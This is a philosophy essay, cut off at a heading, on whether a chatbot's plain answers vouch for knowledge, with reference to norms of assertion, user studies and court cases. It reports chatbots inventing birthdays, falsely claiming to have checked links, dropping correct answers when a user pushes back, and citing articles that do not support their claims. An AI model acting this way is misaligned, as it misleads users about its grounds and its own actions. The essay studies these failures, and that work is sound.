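However, readers often rely on declarative sentences without thinking of a speaker. In *On trusting chatbots*, Magnus (2025) gives the example of an online shop whose website lists a product as out of stock. He believes it, acts on it and would tell others, although he has no relationship with anyone who told him. He seems entitled to do so because the shop has arrangements that keep the website roughly in line with the warehouse. A process that ties a sentence to the facts can therefore justify relying on it without an answerable speaker,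 as with a road sign. Training on many agreeing texts ties the gold answer to the facts, but nothing ties Paul's birthday to them, even though the two sentences look alike.

Genre also affects what a declarative sentence conveys. Readers don't take horoscopes or advertising slogans at face value, and people brainstorming together don't challenge every remark. A chatbot can produce all these genres in the same window, but the user's request usually settles which one she is reading. Someone who asks when a library closes wants a fact. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, propose that a chatbot presents something as fact if an average user would reasonably interpret the output as truthful, given its form and content. They add that a factual claim with no sign of doubt would normally pass this test. The test doesn't measure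 what users actually think, but it correctly treats a plain answer about the library's closing time as a statement of fact.

The remaining objection is that readers who know chatbots are unreliable will discount their answers, as people discount the stories of a friend who exaggerates. If every user knew that chatbots invent birthdays, a birthday stated without qualification might convey only that the date is as good a guess as any. But it is still fair to ask the friend whether a story is true, and he remains responsible for what he says even when his listeners discount it. Discounting also protects listeners only if they can tell which stories to discount, and Magnus argues that with chatbots they usually can't.

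### Cues that chatbots upset

Magnus examines five methods that readers use to decide whether to believe a claim they find online:

- Authority: they ask whether the source is established and reputable. Magnus thinks a chatbot can't be an authority, because it models what people write and not the world they write about.
- Style: someone who writes like a physicist has usually picked up some physics. A chatbot acquires the style from its training text whether or not it gets the physics right.
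- Content: readers reject claims that are absurd and may accept plausible ones that a speaker sincerely asserts. Magnus says that a chatbot allows only the rejection, because it draws no line between conjecture and assertion.
- Known answers: readers test a source on what they already know and then trust it on neighbouring matters. A chatbot can be right about one topic and wrong about the next.
- Several sources: readers believe what more than one source reports. Magnus sees little gain in asking several chatbots, or one chatbot several times.

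Magnus's main example is a question about the James-Rudner-Douglas thesis, a label that appears in only a handful of philosophy papers. In one exchange in 2023, ChatGPT 3.5 replied that the thesis was named after William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis, though the label itself shows that the last two names are wrong. When Magnus asked about the thesis without asking anything else first, ChatGPT replied that it had no information. When he first asked about inductive risk, a related and much-discussed topic, it could answer well and then produce several paragraphs about the thesis, often terrible ones. A reader who had tested ChatGPT on inductive risk would have trusted those paragraphs because of the good answer before them.

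The argument about style holds up best. Newer systems make fewer mistakes on many subjects, so their fluent sentences are true more often than ChatGPT 3.5's were. But fluency still doesn't help a reader tell the true sentences from the false ones, because a system writes both in the same way.

Magnus is too pessimistic about asking the same chatbot again. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Adam Kalai's birthday, and a user who saw all three would have known that at least two were wrong. Disagreement between answers is good evidence that the chatbot is guessing, although agreement is weaker evidence of truth, since a chatbot can repeat a mistake. The argument about authority is also dated, because a chatbot that finds the closing time on the library's page and links to it lets the reader rely on the library's authority instead of the chatbot's.

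Chatbots do sometimes distinguish conjecture from assertion, but they do so unreliably. ChatGPT replied that it had no information about the thesis, but a change in the preceding conversation was enough to remove that reply. This inconsistency can mislead users, because someone who sees a chatbot admit ignorance once may infer that it has grounds for its answer whenever it doesn't admit ignorance.

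### Whether training rewards a confident tone

*The Polite Liar* blames the uniformly confident wording on reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this form of post-training, people choose the better of two answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the developer trains the chatbot to give answers that this model scores highly. The paper claims that raters mark down answers that admit uncertainty, so the chatbot learns to sound sure. It even describes a system of rewards in which "truth carries no gradient", meaning that truth has no influence on how training changes the model.

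The paper illustrates the behaviour well with a conversation from October 2024, in which a commercial model gave the time in Tokyo as 3:47 p.m. When the user objected that it had no access to real-time data, it agreed and apologised. But such transcripts don't show what caused the behaviour, and the paper reports no experiment of its own that would. In one study it cites, by Ayers and colleagues, evaluators preferred a chatbot's replies to physicians' for quality and empathy, but the study didn't check accuracy separately. It shows that presentation can improve an answer's ratings, but not that people rate a confident answer above a hedged one when both are equally accurate.

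To test directly whether raters' preferences make models hedge less, researchers could give raters the same answers with and without hedges, train one model on their choices and another on choices that ignored tone, and compare how often each model hedged. Wachter and colleagues cite experimental evidence that raters find assertive-sounding outputs more believable, but say its strength and generality need further research. Kalai and colleagues offer another explanation, that common tests reward guessing, which would lead models to invent answers confidently even if no rater preferred confident ones.

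Raters can prefer factual answers, as Wachter and colleagues note, and can mark down errors they recognise, so the claim that truth has no influence is too strong. Truth probably matters least where raters can't check it. No rater could tell whether Paul Amsel was born on 9 July or 2 November, so raters would have to choose between two answers about his birthday by their tone and completeness.

*The Polite Liar* is more convincing when it separates calibration from honest wording. A model that has 70% confidence in each of 50 answers and gets 35 right is perfectly calibrated on those answers. But if it states all 50 plainly, readers have no reason to expect 15 errors. Whatever causes the confident tone, a developer can't remove its effect just by improving the model's internal probabilities.

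### Whether models grasp vouching

Models may learn what a plain statement vouches for from the human conversation in their training text. Zheng and colleagues tested this with 200 propositions and 12 models: eleven open-weight models from the Qwen, K2-Horizon and Gemma families, and Claude Haiku 5.5. Each proposition appeared in a Moorean sentence ("The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that"), a harmless sentence ending "but that's okay" and a contradiction ending "but it isn't". The models were most likely to answer that the harmless sentences made sense, followed by the Moorean sentences and then the contradictions. People rank the sentences in the same order. The only model that departed from this order was Haiku with reasoning switched on.

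Memorized wording doesn't explain this. No family became more accepting of the Moorean sentence overall when the researchers reworded its second half or inserted other material before that half. Memorized wording also doesn't explain the worksheet experiment, where acceptance of the same words rose sharply once Robin was reading them aloud.

Another control tested whether a classroom setting makes any Moorean sentence acceptable. In the same setting, Robin says, "It's my turn, but I don't believe that," although "It's my turn" isn't on her worksheet. Acceptance of this sentence fell by 4 points when models used reasoning and rose by 10 when they didn't. Most models therefore made an allowance for the words Robin was reading rather than for everything she said in class.

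The researchers next asked whether these verdicts come from reasoning about what a speaker needs. They described 12 situations that Robin might be in, such as having evidence that she doesn't believe, misspeaking, or reading aloud. As speakers, the models rated how likely Robin was to say each of four sentences in each situation: that the gate is closed, that it isn't, that she doesn't know, or the Moorean sentence. As listeners, they took a sentence as given and rated how likely it was that Robin had been in each situation. If a model reasons about the speaker when it listens, it should consider only the situations in which, according to its own ratings as a speaker, she would have said the sentence.

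In the speaker task, the Qwen, Gemma and Haiku models came closest to the belief norm. In cases like the skywalk, they had Robin say what she believed, that the skywalk is not safe, despite her evidence that it is. With reasoning on, the K2 models fitted an evidence norm equally well. In the listener task, most models departed from the rule they had just applied. With reasoning on, the model families accepted between 27% and 58% of the situations that their own speakers had ruled out. Reasoning made this mismatch more common in every family. Only 4 of the 24 combinations of model and reasoning setting matched across the two tasks in every situation.

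In many of the errors, the models in effect required belief when they spoke for Robin but only evidence when they interpreted her. If she had good evidence but no belief, the models would not use the Moorean sentence as speakers, yet as listeners they judged that she might well have said it. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models learned the paradox as a fact about sentences and not as a requirement on speakers.

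The evidence supports the first part of that conclusion better than the second. People may also be inconsistent when they rate 12 situations in two directions, so only a similar test on people would show how much mismatch is normal. The researchers also warn that larger proprietary models may behave differently, and that a model's written reasoning may not reflect the computation that produced its verdict. Even a perfect score would leave open the main practical question of whether a model applies the requirement to its own assertions, because every item is about Robin. A model could judge correctly what Robin must have before she speaks and still state Paul Amsel's birthday without any basis. To apply the requirement to itself, it would have to connect the rule with its own confidence, which the experiment doesn't test.

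### How users call a chatbot to account

Users' reactions to errors are another kind of evidence, because people challenge only what they think someone or something has claimed. Erdal (2025), in *I thought having a robot would make my life easier mister*, looked for such challenges in WildChat, a collection of about a million conversations with ChatGPT from April 2023 to April 2024. The study used conversation analysis, which examines how each turn responds to the one before. It identified 24 conversations in which users pursued a factual error over several turns, and analysed six closely.

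In one conversation, ChatGPT gave the asteroid Perdix the number 11195. The user asked whether it wasn't 8758, and ChatGPT apologised and agreed. The user then asked, "why did you say 11195? did you hallucinate?", and later asked where the wrong number had come from. In another conversation, a user tested ChatGPT by asking for the lyrics of a hymn he evidently knew already. Marsili's account predicts these challenges. The users expected a defence or a retraction, and at least one didn't regard an apology as enough.

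ChatGPT often supplied both, but they had little to do with its grounds. After giving one user several dead links for a laptop's drivers, it suggested that the link might have changed "since I last checked", although it had never checked any link. Another user corrected its account of a Canadian court case in which a patient known as Nancy B. won the right to refuse treatment, pointing out that she had made the choice herself. ChatGPT agreed, but then described her as being in a coma and unable to decide. Erdal calls this performative accountability, because the reply looks like an explanation but ChatGPT has no record of the past to draw on.

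Pütz and Esposito staged an exchange, which Erdal reproduces, that illustrates the same point with arithmetic. A chatbot stated that 9791 is not a prime number. Asked whether it was sure, it apologised and said that 9791 is prime, which is correct. Asked again, it apologised again and returned to the wrong answer. A speaker who takes responsibility for a claim retracts it because she finds she can't defend it, but this chatbot changed its answer because someone had questioned it, so its retraction was no better evidence than its original statement.

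Six conversations can't establish how most users understand plain answers, particularly since Erdal searched for users who complained. Some of these users treated ChatGPT more like a faulty tool. The user with the court case opened a fresh chat after two bad answers and eventually pasted in 175 words of correct information. The conversations also come from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and current systems can often look up a link before giving it. The conversations do show that some users take plain answers to be claims backed by grounds, and that a chatbot can keep appearing to have grounds when it has none to give.

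### What a general warning cancels

Developers might reply that they have told users not to take answers this way, through general warnings that the system can make mistakes. These warnings aren't attached to any particular claim. Wachter and colleagues collected several. OpenAI warned that ChatGPT "may produce inaccurate information about people, places or facts". Google advised users to double-check Gemini's responses and offered a feature for doing so, but warned that the feature could also make mistakes. The companies' descriptions of their products were more encouraging. Microsoft warned that Bing's chatbot could give convincing but inaccurate responses, but it also invited people to use the chatbot to "Get an actual answer".

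Moore's paradox provides a way to test whether a warning cancels what a plain answer conveys. "Paul Amsel's birthday is 9 July, but I have no information about his birthday" is absurd because the second half cancels what the first half conveys. There is nothing absurd about "Paul Amsel's birthday is 9 July, but I sometimes make mistakes". Any honest person could add that warning to any statement. A speaker who sometimes makes mistakes can still have good grounds for this date, so the warning doesn't cancel the impression that the speaker has them.

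The author of a book may likewise write in the preface that some errors must remain, yet still assert every sentence in the chapters that follow. A reader who finds a false sentence may ask where it came from. Philosophers call this tension the preface paradox. But the author has separate grounds for each sentence, whereas the chatbot has grounds for only some of its sentences.

A warning could at most give an error rate, and the usual wording doesn't even do that. Magnus argues that a single rate would mean little, because accuracy depends on the chatbot, its latest update, the topic and the phrasing of the question. Even with an accurate rate, users couldn't tell which claim is doubtful. They need a reason to check Paul's birthday but not the symbol for gold, and a notice that appears beneath all four sample answers can't give them one.

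General warnings are useful because they make it harder to complain that the developer concealed the system's fallibility, and they give people a reason to check an answer before relying on it for anything important. A narrower notice could do more. If a developer stated prominently that its chatbot invents birthdays for private individuals, a user who had read this would have no reason to assume that Paul's date had any backing. So the usual warnings don't cancel what a plain answer vouches for because they are too general.

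### Careless speech

Wachter and colleagues think the usual notices are easy to miss, and they call much of the text above them careless speech. They define careless speech as text that responds to a request for facts, reaches the user as authoritative or factually correct, and has at least one of a list of defects. The list includes false or invented statements, one-sided sources, missing context, missing signs of uncertainty and references that don't support the text. In December 2023, for example, someone asked Bing's chatbot why Boris Johnson, the former British prime minister, had been indicted. He hadn't been, but the chatbot described a political scandal and linked to a *Financial Times* article about the troubles of Johnson and Donald Trump. The link made the answer look better supported than a bare statement, and only a reader who opened the article could discover that it wasn't.

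The definition counts the sample answer about Ruth Amsel's birthday as careless speech, even though the answer is true. It treats a missing sign of uncertainty as a defect when the training data contain few relevant sources or when answers vary between attempts, and both conditions hold for her birthday. This seems right, because the answer vouches for grounds that don't exist. The library answer is a harder case. It counts as careless speech simply because it is false, even though the chatbot consulted the best available page and reported it accurately. "Careless" is a strange word for that. A definition based on what an answer vouches for would distinguish an accurate report of the library's outdated page from an invented date.

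Magnus calls chatbot output bullshit in Harry Frankfurt's sense, meaning speech produced without concern for whether it is true. Wachter and colleagues think this description fits an unrestricted model but not one that developers have adjusted partly for accuracy. They also don't attribute care to the model. They think careless speech results from the provider's design decisions, including whether an uncertain answer looks different from a certain one.

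### What tribunals and courts have made of plain answers

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal gave more weight to a chatbot's plain statement than to the correct information on a linked page. Jake Moffatt booked a flight in November 2022 after his grandmother's death. A chatbot on the airline's website suggested that he could apply for a reduced bereavement fare afterwards, but employees later told him that Air Canada didn't allow this. The chatbot's answer had included a link to the correct policy, according to DWW's *BC tribunal finds Air Canada liable for inaccurate advice*.

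The tribunal did not accept that Moffatt should have relied on that page instead. It reasoned that a consumer need not check one part of a website against another, according to Business Law Today. *A Word of Caution*, by the law firm McMillan, reports that it did not matter whether the information came from a static page or a chatbot. The airline also tried to rely on terms in its contract but failed to produce them, according to a passage quoted in a mailing-list discussion recorded by Daly (2024). *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man* (Thompson, 2024) reports that the tribunal found a negligent misrepresentation and awarded $650.88 in damages.

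The decision supports the view that a plain answer on a company's own website vouches for its content. The linked page contradicted the chatbot on the point at issue, yet the link did not excuse the company. A general warning would have been less specific than that page, so it is hard to see why it would have excused the company either. But the case is a limited precedent for language models. McMillan notes that the decision leaves it unclear whether the chatbot used artificial intelligence, and Business Law Today points out that the tribunal is not a court.

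A state court in Georgia gave warnings more weight in *Walters v. OpenAI* in May 2025. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist, Frederick Riehl, that a lawsuit accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzlement. The court held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as a statement of actual fact. Its reasoning included both OpenAI's general warnings and the fact that ChatGPT had told Riehl, in the same conversation, that it couldn't open the link to the lawsuit. The second warning was about this particular summary, and is close to the second half of "Paul Amsel's birthday is 9 July, but I have no information about his birthday." The ruling therefore doesn't show that general warnings would have been enough on their own.

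The regional court in Hamburg took a stricter view in September 2025, when it issued an interim order against xAI. The company's chatbot Grok had posted on X that taxpayers funded Campact, a German campaign group. The court treated this as a factual claim that xAI had made its own by publishing it through Grok's account. ChatGPT had told Riehl that it couldn't read the document it went on to summarise, but Grok's post stated its claim plainly, with no such admission.

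## Applying the knowledge norm

If giving a plain answer means vouching for some basis, the next question is how good that basis must be. The knowledge norm sets a demanding standard. In Williamson's wording, one must assert a claim only if one knows it. Benton's *Knowledge is the Norm of Assertion* defends this norm and quotes Williamson's comparison with commands. Someone who asserts without knowing lacks the authority to do so, just as a private lacks the authority to give orders to a colonel.

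### The lottery

Suppose you hold one of 20 million tickets in a lottery with a single winner. The draw has taken place, but nobody has announced the result. A friend who knows only the odds tells you, "Your ticket lost." In *Knowledge, Assertion, and Lotteries*, DeRose (1996) discusses a lottery of this size and observes that "It's probably a loser" and even "It's quite certain that it's a loser" seem fine, but that the unqualified "It's a loser" does not. If you threw the ticket away and then learned that your friend knew only the odds, you could fairly complain, because you assumed that he had seen the result.

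Williamson's argument from such cases runs as follows:

1. The flat statement is improper, even if the ticket did lose.
2. Its truth therefore isn't enough to make it proper.
3. High probability isn't enough either, because the organisers can make the odds as long as you like by selling more tickets.
4. Your friend doesn't know that the ticket lost.
5. The best explanation of why he may not say so is that he doesn't know it.

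According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Matthew Weiner, who defends the truth norm, thinks general principles of conversation can explain lottery cases without the knowledge norm. Benton himself gives the lottery argument little weight because some people don't find the flat statement improper, including Turri, who otherwise defends the knowledge norm.

A chatbot can easily be in your friend's position. Suppose a user asks whether Ruth Amsel was born on 29 February. That date comes once in 1,461 days, so a system with no information about her can be about 99.93% confident that she wasn't. If it replies, "Ruth Amsel was not born on 29 February," its answer is true, but the user will assume that it has found her date of birth. Under the knowledge norm, the system may say only that a leap-day birthday is very unlikely.

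### Graham's objection

Benton relies less on lotteries than on evidence from conversation, such as Moore's paradox and the question "How do you know?" He argues that people who assert something represent themselves as knowing it, and that a rule allowing speakers to assert only what they know would explain why. Under such a rule, people who assert something present themselves as satisfying the rule, just as people who give orders present themselves as having the authority to give them.

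Graham (2023), in *Knowledge is Not Our Norm of Assertion*, is willing to grant the first step but rejects the second. He argues that how speakers represent themselves is a fact about language, and that something other than a rule could produce it. His example is Peter van Elswyk's proposal that an unqualified sentence such as "Whales are mammals" contains a silent "I know". Some languages have compulsory grammatical markers that show how the speaker knows something, and on this proposal English has an unpronounced equivalent. "Whales are mammals, but I don't know they are" would then sound contradictory because of what its parts mean. Graham adds that the usual purpose of asserting might also explain the evidence. People who walk into a shop, for example, represent themselves as interested in buying something, but they are allowed to leave without buying anything.

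Benton's general reply to sceptics is that the knowledge norm explains all the evidence at once, and that they must work out a rival explanation and show that it is better. This is fair against a critic who only speculates, but van Elswyk has worked out his proposal. One could accept both the silent "I know" and the knowledge norm, as Benton notes, but the conversational evidence would then give little reason to accept the norm.

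Defenders do better with evidence that concerns permission directly. People who don't know the answer to a question often reply, "I can't say." It would also be absurd for a clerk to say that she has no idea whether your case is under review but can tell you that it is. Turri (2016), in *Knowledge and the Norm of Assertion*, takes "can" in such sentences to express permission, so that a speaker who lacks knowledge lacks permission to assert. However, "can" also expresses ability, and someone who doesn't know the time is unable to tell you what it is. Graham's objection therefore stands, at least against the argument from conversation.

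The dispute over whether a rule requires knowledge for assertion matters less for guesses than for the library answer, which was well supported but false. If a plain answer represents the speaker as knowing, a chatbot that states an invented birthday misleads its user whether or not there is such a rule.

### Truth, belief and luck

Knowledge requires at least that a claim be true, that the knower believe it and that the belief not be true by luck. The answers about the library and Paul Amsel fail the first condition. A speaker may have little control over whether an answer meets that condition. If the chatbot had read the same page before the library changed its hours, it would have given the same answer by the same method and complied with the norm.

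The belief condition is harder to apply. If the patterns of activity that Marks and Tegmark found in LLaMA models amount to beliefs, some systems may literally meet the condition. Otherwise, we can look for a substitute in the system's behaviour. A system treats a claim as settled if it gives the same answer however the user phrases the question, relies on the claim when answering related questions, and keeps to it when someone expresses doubt without new evidence. The gold answer would normally pass this test. The chatbot asked about 9791 would fail, because it changed its verdict whenever the user asked if it was sure.

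A third option is to drop the belief condition. Willard-Kyle's *Being in a Position to Know is the Norm of Assertion* proposes that one may assert something only if one is in a position to know it, a rule that deliberately separates assertion from belief. The rule suits speakers such as the visitor to the glass skywalk, who had excellent evidence that it was safe but couldn't bring herself to believe it. It also suits a system with good evidence and no beliefs, though a critic could reply that only something capable of knowing can be in a position to know. If so, the rule has to apply to a person or company that speaks through the system.

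The answer about Ruth's birthday is true by luck. It also changes from one attempt to the next, but a developer could fix that by making the system always pick the most probable token. The system might then answer 14 March every time. That answer would be true and consistent but still lucky, because nothing in the system connects the date with Ruth.

### Safety and rewording

Many philosophers use safety to explain how knowledge excludes luck. They call an answer safe if it would not easily have been false. More precisely, the method that produced it must not lead to a false answer in any nearby possibility, meaning any way things might have gone that differs only slightly from how they did go.

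Suppose a user asks a chatbot, "Did the Millbrook bridge open before the railway station?" and it correctly answers yes. If she had asked whether the station opened before the bridge, it would also have answered yes, because it agrees with whichever order the user suggests. She could easily have put the station first, so the true answer is unsafe and doesn't count as knowledge. Repeating the original question wouldn't reveal the problem, since the chatbot would give the same true answer every time.

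The chatbot's answer could easily have been different, even though the bridge could not easily have opened later than it did. The same is true in mathematics, to which safety also applies, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge*. The number 9791 is prime in every possibility, so even a guess that it is prime would be safe if we considered only that sentence. We therefore have to ask whether the same method could easily have produced a false answer to that question or a similar one.

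Developers can test some nearby possibilities by rewording a question, changing the earlier conversation or sampling several answers. These tests can show that an answer is unsafe, but passing them doesn't establish safety. A system may consistently repeat a popular misconception, or rely on a page that happens to be right today but that nobody maintains. There is also no exact measure of how near a possibility must be to count. DeRose argues that the standard for "know" varies with the conversation. On his view, a library's website might be a good enough source for a casual visitor but not for someone planning an event there.

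Every false answer breaches the knowledge norm, because nobody can know something false. But giving some false answers doesn't mean that a system never knows anything. Someone who is hopeless at remembering birthdays can know her own address. Similarly, the fact that a chatbot invents birthdays is little reason to think that its answer about the symbol for gold is unsafe, meaning that it could easily have been wrong. The theorems on unavoidable error therefore don't show that a language model must breach the norm whenever it answers.

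### Odds and sources

The lottery example raises a more serious doubt. Your friend's claim was very probably true, but he didn't know it was. A language model also works with probabilities, and if its grounds for its answers are always like his, it never knows anything, however often it is right.

Some fallible support differs from the friend's. Suppose a newspaper prints winning lottery numbers and misprints one in 10,000. A reader who learns the winning number from it runs 2,000 times your friend's risk of error, yet it is natural to say that she knows which number won and that he didn't know your ticket had lost. The newspaper printed that number because it was drawn, and would probably have printed a different one if a different one had been drawn. The odds your friend relied on would have been the same whichever ticket won.

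The best case for treating a model's support as merely statistical starts with how it produces answers. The model produced "Au" and "9 July" in the same way, by repeatedly choosing among probable tokens. Without a search tool, it consults no text when it answers, and it keeps no record of which texts led to an answer, so it can't identify the basis for that answer. A developer may establish that claims with 99% confidence are true 99% of the time, but that is a fact about a large group of claims, like the proportion of lottery tickets that lose. Raising the figure to 99.9% would only make each claim more probable, as selling more tickets makes each ticket more likely to lose. On this view, the knowledge norm forbids every plain answer that a model gives from training alone, including the one about gold.

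The best argument that a language model can know its answers is based on what produced its probabilities. Chemists write "Au" because that is the symbol for gold, and their texts shaped the model during training, so it now answers "Au". If chemists had chosen a different symbol, both the texts and the answer would have been different. The answer is therefore connected to the fact as the newspaper was to the draw, though through more steps. Similarly, a chemist who learned the symbol at school knows it, even though she probably can't name the textbook and her memory has an error rate too.

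The second argument is more convincing about gold, because the first would also imply that the chemist doesn't know. But it doesn't show that models have this kind of support for everything they say. Nothing connects Ruth's birth with the answer "14 March", and the leap-day answer relies only on the calendar. Other cases fall in between. If one old newsletter in the training text mentioned Ruth's birthday, the model might give the right date on four attempts out of ten. Its answer would then be connected with the fact, but too weakly to be safe.

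A confidence figure therefore can't show whether the system knows something. The leap-day claim isn't knowledge even though it has 99.93% confidence, while an answer with 98% confidence that rests on a reliable document may well be.

The case for source-based support is strongest when a chatbot retrieves a document and cites it. The chatbot can then answer the question "How do you know?", and the user can read the source. Its answer can depend on the document's contents even though it processes them by assigning probabilities to tokens, just as a person can learn by reading even though the brain works through chemistry.

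A citation doesn't prove such dependence. Bing's chatbot linked to a real newspaper article that didn't support its claim about Boris Johnson's indictment. A developer can test for dependence by altering the source, for example by giving the system a copy of the library's page that lists the closing time as 4 p.m. instead of 5 p.m. If the answer changes to 4 p.m., it depends on the page, but if it stays at 5 p.m., it came from somewhere else and the citation is misleading. The original library answer would have passed this test, but it was false because the page no longer depended on the library's actual hours.

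### A hundred answers at 99%

Now suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers from good sources. Each has a 99% chance of being true, and the errors are independent. The chance that all 100 are true is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

or about 37%. On average, one answer in each such batch will be false. May the system still state every answer plainly?

This is a numerical version of the preface paradox. It is a problem for the knowledge norm because people can apparently gain knowledge by combining things they already know. If you know that the library is closed and you know that it is raining, you can know that both are true. A system that knows each of the 100 answers could therefore know that all of them are true, even though the chance that they all are was only 37%.

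One response is scepticism, which denies that the system knows any of the answers, but this would also rule out most everyday knowledge, since nearly all of it involves small risks. Another is to deny that combining things one knows always produces knowledge. Williamson (2009), in *Probability and Danger*, thinks we need neither response, because safety isn't a matter of probability. A claim is safe if it is true in every nearby possibility, so if each of the 100 answers is safe, they are also safe together, even though their small risks add up to a large one. Williamson accepts that in extreme cases people know truths that were objectively improbable.

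On this view, if all 100 answers are true and safe, the system may state each one. If one is false, it may state the other 99 and breaches the norm with the false one. Unfortunately, the two batches can look the same to the system. Williamson's view also seems to allow it, in the first case, to announce that all 100 answers are correct. This is hard to accept from a system whose developer knows that about 63% of such batches contain an error. A cautious developer could let the system state each answer but not vouch for the whole batch, and publish the error rate separately. Someone who needs all 100 to be right could then decide to check them. (If the answers all came from one document, errors might cluster, and the chance that all were true could be as high as 99%.)

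The leap-day example shows again that we can't tell from the probabilities alone what the system may say. If it told each of 100 users that a different stranger was not born on 29 February, the chance that all the answers were true would be about 93%. That is much higher than 37%, but if Williamson is right about lotteries, the system is still not permitted to state any of the answers plainly.

### Excuses for machines

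On Williamson's view, the one false answer in the batch is an excused breach of the knowledge norm if the system relied on a good source. In a passage that Benton quotes, Williamson says that someone may reasonably assert a claim she doesn't know "because it is very probable on one's evidence that one knows" it.

A speaker has an excuse for a false assertion only if her evidence made it probable that she knew the claim, not merely that the claim was true. Someone who reads the library's closing time on its website very probably knows it, so she has an excuse if the page is wrong. Someone who says that a stranger was not born on 29 February, relying only on how rarely that date occurs, is very probably right, but she has no reason to think she knows it. If she is wrong, she has no excuse, even though her claim was more probable than the one about the library.

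*Epistemic normativity and the justification-excuse distinction* discusses Mikkel Gerken's charge that defenders of the norm appeal to excuses ad hoc, only to protect it from counterexamples. Williamson's general theory, which distinguishes three kinds of norm, helps to answer this charge. For promises, the primary norm is to keep them, the secondary norm is to be disposed to keep them, and the tertiary norm is to do what a person with that disposition would do. If you promise to meet a friend and set out in good time, but miss the meeting because your train breaks down, you have broken the primary norm but complied with the tertiary one.

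Williamson applies the same structure to belief and holds that a belief satisfying only the tertiary norm is excused, not justified. Dykstra, in *What is the tertiary norm of belief?*, objects that Williamson's supporting cases don't satisfy the tertiary norm once it is stated carefully. If so, we need another reason to say that satisfying it provides only an excuse. *Justification, excuse, and dispositions to follow norms* (2026) argues that defenders of the knowledge norm can still use excuses to explain away judgments that seem to count against it.

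Whether a machine can have an excuse depends partly on whether anyone can blame it. If Butlin and Viebahn are right that chatbots have nothing to lose, a chatbot that gives a false answer neither has nor needs an excuse, like a thermometer with a false reading. We can still compare its behaviour with the tertiary norm. A system disposed to make plain statements only when it knew them to be true would have reported the closing time on the library's page, but it would not have given a birthday for either of the Amsels. This comparison helps us separate errors that require a better source from those that require a better system. It also shows that giving Ruth's birthday was a fault, even though the date was right.

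Only people and companies can have excuses in the full sense. The developer of a general-purpose chatbot could reasonably trust the library's own website. If the library had put the chatbot on its website and endorsed its answers, the library would have a much weaker excuse, because its staff forgot to update the page. The developer has no good excuse for the answer about Paul's birthday, because it could have measured how often the system invents birthdays.

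Benton thinks every rule of this kind comes with a rule for guidance. In this case, the guidance is to refrain from asserting something when you judge that you don't know it. A developer can try to train a system to follow that guidance, but nobody can train it to be right every time its evidence misleads it.

### Permitted answers and good answers

Knowledge might instead be the standard for good assertions, with a lower standard for permitted ones. *Prescriptive and Evaluative Norms of Assertion* (Ichikawa 2024) reviews a book by Christoph Kelp and Mona Simion that separates these two roles. Prescriptive norms determine whether a speaker may make an assertion, and evaluative norms determine whether the assertion is good. Kelp and Simion still accept the knowledge norm as prescriptive. Under their evaluative norm, an assertion is good if it is disposed to give hearers knowledge when it functions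 normally in normal conditions.

The two norms can conflict when applied to a chatbot's answers. The library answer breaches the knowledge norm but is arguably good, because libraries normally keep their websites up to date and people normally learn closing times from them. The gold answer satisfies the knowledge norm. But if the chatbot states guesses in the same way, a user who believes everything it states could easily have formed a false belief instead, so it is doubtful whether she gains knowledge even from the gold answer. Guessing therefore makes a chatbot's well-supported answers less valuable to its users, a harm that the knowledge norm doesn't capture because it applies to each answer separately.

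Graham favours a division of this kind, on which the best assertions express knowledge but permissible ones require less. This would allow the library answer while accepting that something went wrong with it. Ichikawa doubts that we have to choose a single norm. In the card game Uno, players must follow the rules about which cards they can play, and they must also call out "uno" when they play their second-last card. Likewise, speakers could be subject to both a knowledge norm and a justification norm. If knowledge requires justification, an unsupported claim violates both norms, so claims like the Amsels' birthdays can't show which one is correct. For that we need cases like the library answer, where the support is good but knowledge is missing.

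Ichikawa also questions whether the purpose of spreading knowledge leads to the knowledge norm in particular. Kelp and Simion think enforcing the norm makes assertion more reliable, which Ichikawa interprets as increasing the share of assertions that give hearers knowledge. He points out that other rules would do this too, such as a rule against telling people what they already know. He even considers rules that require people to speak, for example when they know something their audience doesn't.

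Such a rule would be useful for a chatbot. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers, of which 80 give users knowledge. If it withholds 15 of the other 20, the share of its answers that give knowledge rises from 80% to about 94%. But it could reach 100% by giving only one of the 80 good answers and refusing every other question, and users would miss the other 79. The knowledge norm would allow this because it never requires anyone to speak.

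## Applying the justified-belief and reasonable-belief norms

Under the knowledge norm, the library answer is a breach, although the chatbot accurately reported the closing time on the library's outdated page. Defenders of weaker norms think the answer broke no rule, because someone whose well-grounded claim turns out to be false has been unlucky and has done nothing that needs excusing.

### Two ways of taking it back

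Kvanvig, in *Assertion, Knowledge, and Lotteries*, defends this view by distinguishing between taking back only the content of an assertion and also taking back the act of asserting it. Suppose you look out of the window in winter and say that there is snow outside, but it is foam put there by a film crew. When you find out, you withdraw the claim, but you needn't regret having made it. In Kvanvig's example, Billy Bob reads a tabloid headline and tells his friend Sue that George Bush is a communist. When Sue points out that tabloids aren't trustworthy, he admits that he shouldn't have said it. Kvanvig thinks this would be the right response even if the claim had been true. A norm of assertion governs an activity, so he infers that speakers break it only when they should take back the act as well as the content.

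The same distinction applies to the two birthdays and the library answer. If a user complains that she found the library locked, it is enough to tell her that it now closes at 1 p.m. on Saturdays. The date the chatbot gave for Ruth Amsel's birthday is right and needs no correction, but the chatbot still shouldn't have given it.

Simion (2016), in *Assertion: Just One Way to Take It Back*, argues that a speaker cannot take back the content alone. A proposition by itself commits nobody to anything, because people can also ask about it or promise to make it true. The commitment comes from presenting it as true, so a speaker who drops the commitment takes back the whole assertion. Simion instead explains the difference between the cases by whether the speaker is to blame. A driver who speeds because his well-maintained speedometer has just broken has still exceeded the limit, but he is not to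 blame. A driver who speeds because he relied on his three-year-old son to read the speedometer is to blame. Billy Bob is like the second driver because he relied on a bad source.

Kvanvig defends the distinction in *Reply to Simion* and questions her explanation. He may not need two kinds of retraction, because he could just say that speakers should regret some false assertions and not others. But people regret things they are to blame for, so Simion's explanation fits these reactions equally well. The reactions therefore don't show whether the library answer broke a norm.

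### Justification and high probability

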